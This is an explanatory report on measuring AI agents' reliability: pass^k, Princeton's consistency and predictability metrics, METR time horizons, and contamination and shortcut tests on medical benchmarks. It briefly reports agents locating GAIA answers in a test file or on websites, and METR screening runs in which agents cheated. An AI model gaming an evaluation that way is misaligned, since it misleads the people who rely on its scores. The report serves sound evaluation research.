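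*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared prompted models with models trained further on particular authors' books. With the further-trained models, the difference between expert and lay preferences on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, and both groups preferred the AI's writing. The experts had apparently noticed a weakness in the prompted models that lay readers missed and that further training removed.

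Lay approval is much weaker evidence of quality in medicine and law than in fiction. General readers are a novel's customers, so it is fair to say that a book they enjoy is a good book. They hardly agreed with one another about quality, so there may be no correct verdict for experts to give. A patient may also enjoy a clear and friendly answer, but she needs it to be right, and she may only find out months later that it was wrong.

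### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts can also overestimate AI when they have to judge something before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, specialists in language technology rated AI research proposals higher than proposals from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out one proposal each, chosen at random within the researcher's preferred topics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the proposals, and human experts had produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the proposals came from scored the results from 1 to 10.

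| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas may have been no worse than the human ones, but they did not deserve the higher scores that reviewers had given them.

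The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. People who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished project could see whether the method had improved anything and whether the researchers had compared it with a serious alternative. The AI proposals also tended to promise expensive studies with native speakers or other human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring in six projects. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusion, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the difference.

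All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so the drop may be larger or smaller with current models. Proposals are probably still hard to judge, though. In most cases, scores given before the work was done were only weakly related to scores given afterward, and AI ideas that seemed more exciting as proposals tended to seem less exciting as papers.

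### Underrating AI after a silly mistake

Observers do not always overestimate AI. According to the small model that Vafa and colleagues trained, people had a 46% chance of changing their estimate after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

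Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some failures of Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the failures were equally useless, but some were stranger, meaning less like mistakes a person would make. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or, more strangely, discuss baby food brands. Trust fell 75% further after the stranger failures. Of the parents who had seen those, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot instead of ordinary articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

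The employer from the beginning of this section would make either error, depending on which result came first. A presenter can leave out a model's silly mistakes, so the audience at a demonstration mainly sees evidence that leads it to expect too much. Social media posts often show the failures instead. Kelly and colleagues began their benchmark by collecting widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which leading models failed at elementary tasks, and someone who knows a model only from such posts will probably underrate it. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that the same people can adopt AI too late and then use it for too much.

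## Succeeding on every attempt

The simplest way to find out whether a success was luck is to give the system the same task again. Researchers summarise the results with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, and its pass^5 is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A company could truthfully report the 97% even though the agent would almost always fail at least once if it did the task every day for a five-day working week.

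Pass@5 suits a programmer whose automatic tests can pick out a working program from five attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) says that the gap between pass@1, the ordinary success rate, and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. It adds that pass@k does not predict how well the model will do after more training.

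If an agent succeeded in three of five runs, squaring 3/5 gives a pass^2 of 36%, but estimates made this way are too high on average. *τ-bench* counts combinations of runs instead. Five runs contain ten pairs, and both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Both runs failed in only one pair, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. For c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n.

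### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 70% of a benchmark's tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. They score about the same on a single run. Over five runs, the steady agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 70%. The erratic agent's pass@5 is almost 100%, but its pass^5 is 0.7^5, or about 17%.

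Raising the average score to the fifth power would give 17% for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one. Researchers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. With a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 2% of them eight times in a row. GPT-4o must therefore have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

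Pass^k measures success over repeated attempts at the same task. If five airline customers bring five different requests, chosen at random, either agent has a 17% chance of handling all five successfully. The steady agent is still the better choice because it fails at the same requests each time.

Outcome consistency measures this steadiness by averaging a score of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The steady agent has a p of 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1. The erratic agent has a p of 0.7, so it scores 0.4², or 0.16. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5, at 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

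Outcome consistency depends on the squared distance of p from its midpoint, so an agent that always fails also scores 1. The score therefore means little unless the success rate is reported with it.

Testing with only a few runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on every task should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that an agent that succeeds in every observed run may still have a true success rate below 100%. An agent with a true rate of 90% has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. More runs reduce the problem. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times and counts a run as a success only if the agent makes every required change and no incorrect ones.

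### Why identical runs differ

Even with random word choice switched off, rounding differences can change which word a model writes when the top candidates are nearly tied. Agents are especially likely to be affected because they write so much. If rounding changes an average of one word in 10,000, an agent that writes 10,000 words during a task has a 63% chance of at least one change.

Other variation comes from outside the agent. In *τ-bench*, another language model plays the customer, so two runs of the same request can involve different conversations. An agent that searches the web may find that a page has changed since the previous run.

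In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) removed these outside causes by giving agents simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, or 1,140 runs in total. The tasks included finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The models chose words with the usual randomness, at a temperature of 1.

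Yagubyan compared the order in which agents used their tools by counting how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one run's list of tools into another's. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average similarity was 0.87. The arguments, or details an agent passes to a tool, were less stable, at 0.69. This score is the number of details two runs share divided by the number of distinct details across the two runs. For example, if two runs search for the same flight but one writes the date as "May 20" and the other as "2026-05-20", they share two of four distinct details, the origin and the destination, and score 0.5.

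Most of these differences in arguments seem to have been harmless, since they did not predict failure. But where the order of tools was most similar across runs, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% elsewhere. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had used every required tool, so skipping one made the run both less similar and wrong.

Vague instructions also increased the variation. On requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the similarity of arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. This is hardly a fault, because a vague request has several reasonable answers. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. All six models are now old and there were only 19 tasks, so these percentages may not hold for current agents.

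### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured outcome consistency as one of twelve metrics. The final version of their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The models attempted the 165 questions in GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The models also attempted the 26 verified airline tasks from *τ-bench*, where an agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

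The protocol called for five ordinary runs of each task, after which the researchers changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of hurried users. A question about the capital of France, for example, became "population of capital of country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Software made some tool calls fail and changed the format of data, such as by turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

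The table gives the airline scores of two OpenAI models released four months apart. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the tasks (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% (Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

| Metric | What a score of 1 means | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | | | |
| Outcome | Each task always succeeds or always fails | 0.795 | 0.829 |
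| Action types | Every run uses the same mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Action order | Every run uses the same actions in the same order | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Resources | Every run takes the same time and money | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| **Robustness** | | | |
| Faults | Tool failures do not lower the success rate | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Environment | New data formats do not lower it | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Rewording | Rewritten instructions do not lower it | 0.872 | 1.000 |
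| **Predictability** | | | |
| Calibration | Stated confidence equals the actual success rate | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | Every success got more confidence than every failure | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | The agent was certain each time, and right about it | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| **Severity** | | | |
| Compliance | The agent never broke a rule | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm | Broken rules did no harm | 0.375 | 0.400 |

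Each robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It rewards both calibration and discrimination.

An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes severity because an average could hide a rare disaster. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks, accuracy rose from 17% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, to 71% for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84.

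Rabanser and colleagues call the reliability gains across all the models small. The gain between these two models looks larger when measured by the distance from a perfect score, which fell by about half. Nearly all of this improvement came from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.82. Consistency was 0.72 for both models.

Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports that the model answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. Each question scores 1 if all attempts have the same result and never scores below 0, so at least 40% of the questions must have had mixed results. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Their use of time and money also varied, especially on GAIA, where a search can take many different paths.

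Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Weak models can also score high on outcome consistency because they consistently get the same questions wrong. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, a model with 12.9% accuracy and one with 79.2% both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, but the weaker model's consistency came mostly from wrong answers.

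Tool failures and new data formats made little difference to most models, but the fault test was fairly mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, after which the test software in the published procedure retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would therefore end in an error that reaches the agent.

Rewording caused more problems, mainly on GAIA, where scores ranged from 0.66 to 1. Most of the newer models handled reworded airline requests well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading has a limited effect. A GAIA agent that misreads a question may begin an entirely different search.

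**Predictability.** Calibration improved. On the airline tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, also tended to improve on these tasks but not on GAIA. On GAIA, the most accurate model scored 0.57 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5, so its confidence gave users almost no help in choosing which answers to check.

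Newer models broke rules far less often. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a compliance score of 0.359, which means Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 64% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity. The harm score in the table is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each case with a violation. The weights are 0.25 for violations the judge rates minor, 0.5 for medium and 1 for severe. GPT-5.5's violations were rare, but its harm score of 0.400 means their average weight was 0.6, slightly worse than medium.

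### How far to trust these scores

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work people give to agents, and 26 airline tasks are very few. The airline scores also seem to come from three runs per task, although the protocol specifies five. GPT-5.5's score of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) rounds to 79.5%. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so the difference in their outcome consistency, 0.829 against 0.795, is a single task.

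Each benchmark used only one agent design, the software that connects the model to its tools and controls what information the model receives. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use different designs, and their reliability might differ. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, where some randomness can help them succeed.

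The researchers fixed two problems after their first draft. Four readers noticed that the original formula for outcome consistency gave a task 0 whenever its runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five counted the same as three. The widely repeated range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency comes from that draft and is out of date. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test computer or on websites that hosted them. For the final version, the researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites.

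Using GPT-4o to judge safety adds another source of error, because it can miss a violation or flag one that didn't happen. The same model wrote the paraphrases, which may not always keep the original meaning. In one published example, from a stronger setting than the main results used, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags in total. An agent could respond differently to those two requests because it interpreted both correctly.

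Equal weights are more debatable, because they make robustness, which is close to its maximum for most models, count as much as consistency, which is not. A bank might care far more about wrong payments than about whether an agent takes the same time on every run. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that they settled the list of metrics before running any experiments, so they could not choose the ones that made progress look slow. They also advise users to look at the separate scores that matter for their own work.

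Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. None of these scores measures that probability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition cannot yet be applied to agents, because nobody has specified the range of requests they will receive or agreed on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without checking the customer's identity could count as a success or a failure, depending on the standard. The study also did not measure people's consistency, so it does not show whether an airline's clerks would be more consistent than the agents.

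Consistency is also not always desirable. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would get a perfect score for consistency but be useless. Even when only one result is correct, an agent that can reach it by several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle, but using those routes lowers its scores on the metrics for action types and order. The researchers therefore let users leave those two metrics out. They also suggest, more speculatively, that agents could explore different strategies during development and follow one fixed plan once customers depend on them.

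## Succeeding on longer tasks

The Princeton researchers tested consistency by giving an agent the same task several times. A long task requires similar consistency within a single run, because the agent has to get many steps right in a row. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 100 steps, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish nine in ten such tasks without an error, it would have to get no more than about one step in 950 wrong.

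This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error on one step does not change the chance of an error on another, and that the agent never repairs an error. Neither assumption is true in general. Suppose an agent misunderstands one request in ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong on those requests, but makes no errors on the rest. It still gets 1% of all steps wrong, yet it finishes about 90% of its 100-step tasks, because all the errors fall on the tasks it misunderstood.

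Repairing errors can help as much as avoiding them. If the agent notices and fixes nine errors in ten before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Fixing half of its errors would raise the chance to 61%, the same as making half as many errors. How much an agent can repair depends on the work. A programming agent often gets an error message when its code fails, but a refund agent that pays the wrong customer may get no signal until someone complains.

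### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count, since one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured tasks by the time a person needs for them instead. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord supposed that every minute of a task, in human time, carries the same risk of a failure from which the agent does not recover. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. When it is constant, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as the number of radioactive atoms in a sample halves over a fixed period. If h is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

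success = 2^(−t/h)

The best public models in November 2026 had an h of about 27 hours on one set of tasks, meaning they completed half of the tasks that take a person that long, or more than three working days. According to the formula, such a model would complete 25% of 54-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 8.7 hours (0.32 times h) and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes (0.0145 times h).

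### How METR measures a time horizon

The 27-hour figure is a time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. They include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a program to sort data into categories. Each comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

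METR then pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the length would be two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

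Next, an AI agent attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR's staff check for runs in which the agent cheated, then fit a curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is again the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, and METR fits h and β to each model's passes and failures.

On these tasks, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a 50% horizon of about four minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) more than five hours. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since used new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are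 doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to complete it. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for 27 hours, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent can also run for days without doing anything difficult. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

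The people METR hires also know nothing about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who knew the code well might need much less time. The horizon doesn't carry over to other kinds of work either. METR expects it to be hundreds or thousands of times longer for some economically valuable tasks than for others.

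### Testing the half-life model

METR's curve and Ord's can have the same 50% horizon but give different horizons at higher success rates. The table compares them for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that METR has analysed in unusual detail. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two numbers determine METR's curve, and therefore its horizon at any other success rate.

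| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

The difference comes from the curves' predictions for short tasks. A short task that is a tenth as long as another is a tenth as likely to fail under the half-life model, but only about a quarter as likely under the logistic curve for Opus 4.6.

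The half-life model overestimated the length of tasks this AI model could complete with 80% success by a factor of more than three. It also overestimated GPT-5's performance. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, while the half-life model would predict 44 minutes at 80%.

Part of this disagreement is an artefact of METR's method. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them can flatten the whole curve. In a March 2026 note, METR tried replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper.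 With a 9-hour half-life, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is much closer to METR's adjusted figure.

METR also tried a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5, or about 0.66 after a correction for errors in the human times. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as the logistic one, so the data do not clearly favour either, but they suggest that a constant hazard is too simple.

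A falling hazard could reflect a mixture of tasks that suit an agent and tasks that don't, even if agents don't become more careful as they work. METR's curve is consistent with either explanation, because it compares different tasks of different lengths and doesn't record when an agent went wrong. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian similarly found that, across 26 AI systems, 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the success rates that a standard curve predicts.

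These results seem to fit the steady agent described earlier, which always fails at the same things, better than the half-life model, in which an accident could cause failure at any minute of any task. A user who could tell the two groups of tasks apart could rely on GPT-5 for the third it always solved. The time horizon does not help distinguish them, because the tasks in both groups are about equally long.

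At lower success rates, the choice of curve matters less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both kinds of curve to results on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves rank the AI models in nearly the same order and give 50% horizons of the same order of magnitude.

Length also matters much more in some kinds of work than in others. *Beyond pass@1* reports tests of ten models on 396 tasks of four lengths, with partial credit for the parts an agent completed. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so no single half-life could describe both. The models' ranking also changed with length, and the best model on short tasks was not always the best on long ones. The strongest models were the most prone to what the study calls meltdowns,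 in up to 19% of runs, apparently because they tried ambitious plans and sometimes lost control of them.

### How accurate the horizons are

Longer tasks are expensive to build, and paying people to do them costs even more, so the evidence is thinnest for the strongest models. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that people had been timed on just five of those, with the other lengths estimated. This is the main reason to distrust the exact figure for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally.

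In a March 2026 note, METR examined where this uncertainty comes from. It had mistakenly used a setting that made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the horizons of recent models. Correcting the mistake lowered those models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 happened to be very good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that affected the result most.

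The human times are also imprecise. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data, the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, which would make the strongest models' 50% horizons too high. The same noise makes 80% horizons too low, because some tasks with short listed times are actually long, and failures on them count as failures on short tasks. METR's rough correction for Opus 4.6 lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. If that correction is right, the model is less capable than the headline figure suggests, but its reliability falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

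METR's curve assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, let the data determine this relationship instead and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than the standard one on all 12 measures they used.

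This matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are all old now. It does not undermine the general finding of exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. When they plotted each system's ability without converting it into human time, the chart had almost exactly the same shape as METR's. But they warn that difficulty might level off or rise sharply again among longer tasks. Going from 30 hours to 60 could be almost trivial or very hard, and we can't tell which from the existing tasks.

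*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. METR ignores the people who tried a task and failed, which makes tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction lowered them.

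The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubles every horizon does not affect how fast horizons grow. Only an error that gets larger or smaller with task length would do that. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data cannot rule out. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's measured horizon, and a company deciding whether to trust an agent with an eight-hour job should not rely on that measurement alone.

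### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

An airline would care much more about a 99% horizon than a 50% one, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on at least 99% of 20-minute tasks, METR would need the agent to pass about 300 different tasks in a row, because an agent with a success rate of exactly 99% would do that about 5% of the time (0.99^300 is 0.049). If the agent failed once, METR would need about 470 tasks. It would need as many again for every other task length it wanted to test, and its whole suite had 228 tasks in early 2026.

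Running 30 tasks ten times each would be cheaper but not an adequate substitute. Repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way, so ten runs provide little more information than one about how the agent would do on other tasks. The tasks have to vary in the ways that real work does.

The tasks also have to be almost free of mistakes. If the scoring program is wrong on 1% of tasks, a perfect agent scores 99%, and its results look the same as those of an agent that really fails one task in a hundred. The error rate in the tasks must be well below the failure rate that METR wants to measure, and few benchmarks have so few errors. When METR revised its original 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was faulty.

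Easier tasks would not solve the problem either. METR points out that tasks at the 99% horizon would have to be very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and it is harder to measure reliably how long people take on them. Nobody knows which lengths to test, because the estimates differ widely. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model implies tasks of about ten minutes, while METR's curve implies about 19 seconds.

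METR expects 99% horizons to grow about as fast as 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. If that is right and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, tasks that the best models now complete half the time would reach a 99% success rate in about 22 months with a constant half-life, or about 40 months with a logistic curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6.

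## Succeeding when conditions change

Even a perfectly measured 99% horizon would apply only to tasks like the ones METR used. The Princeton researchers tested robustness with fairly mild changes, rewording requests and making tools fail. Bigger changes can reveal that a high score came from something other than the ability it seemed to measure.

Three problems can make an AI system's test score overstate how well it will do elsewhere. The first is contamination, which means that test material was in the training data. Examiners can detect it with fresh questions. The second is that the system may rely on a shortcut, a clue that works on the test but not elsewhere, such as the longest option usually being right. Examiners can detect this by altering the questions to remove the clue. The third is overfitting, which means that the system was adjusted until it answered the sample questions and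 little else. Examiners can detect it with a hidden test.

### Questions from the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looks for contamination in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A conservative rule flagged 13.8% of its questions as contaminated, and two thirds in the worst subject. But when the researchers tested whether six leading models could reconstruct the questions, they found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions. The estimate therefore depends a lot on the method. Neither figure measures how much contamination raised scores, because a model may have memorised a question it could have answered anyway.

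Fresh questions avoid this problem. The First Proof problems were a good test partly because nobody had published their solutions. However, new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the two scores are hard to compare. Altering old questions keeps the difficulty closer to the original. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at Apple, made this method well known by turning school maths problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. The models of the time, now long out of date, were less accurate on the altered problems. Researchers still use the method.

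### Exam questions without the right answer

The options in a multiple-choice question can be a shortcut, since a model may recognise a diagnosis it could not have produced. In *Green Shielding* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini answered 82.1% of questions correctly on MedQA, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam. Without the options, it answered 59.9% correctly.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked every question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. A model that works out the answer should still get these questions right, but one that picks the most familiar option will probably get them wrong.

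All six models lost accuracy, by 9 to 38 percentage points. The two that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models on 100 MedQA questions.

| Model | Study | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 93% | 84% |
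| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bedi and colleagues | 81% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Afrasyab | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | Afrasyab | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | Afrasyab | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Afrasyab | 96% | 94% |

The newer models lost only 2 to 10 points. In a larger sample of 300 questions, they still chose a wrong option 8% to 16% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, which told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on the position of the right answer.

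Models do worse on harder questions. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on difficult real cases from a medical journal and found that it chose "None of the Above" only about half the time when that was the correct answer. When the researchers replaced that option with "I don't know", the model chose it 25% of the time. They count this as a lack of humility, but "I don't know" is a slightly odd answer for a model that has ruled out every diagnosis on the list.

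Difficulty also seems to matter for a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that when the right answer was missing, the model still gave an answer 17% of the time on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and 54% of the time on a set of expert-level medical questions with images.

### What a fair comparison requires

An altered question can be harder than the original, because choosing "None of the other answers" requires ruling out every other option, while an ordinary question only requires finding the best one. Doctors might lose accuracy too. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Afrasyab gave the altered questions to doctors, so their results do not show whether a loss of 10 points is unusual.

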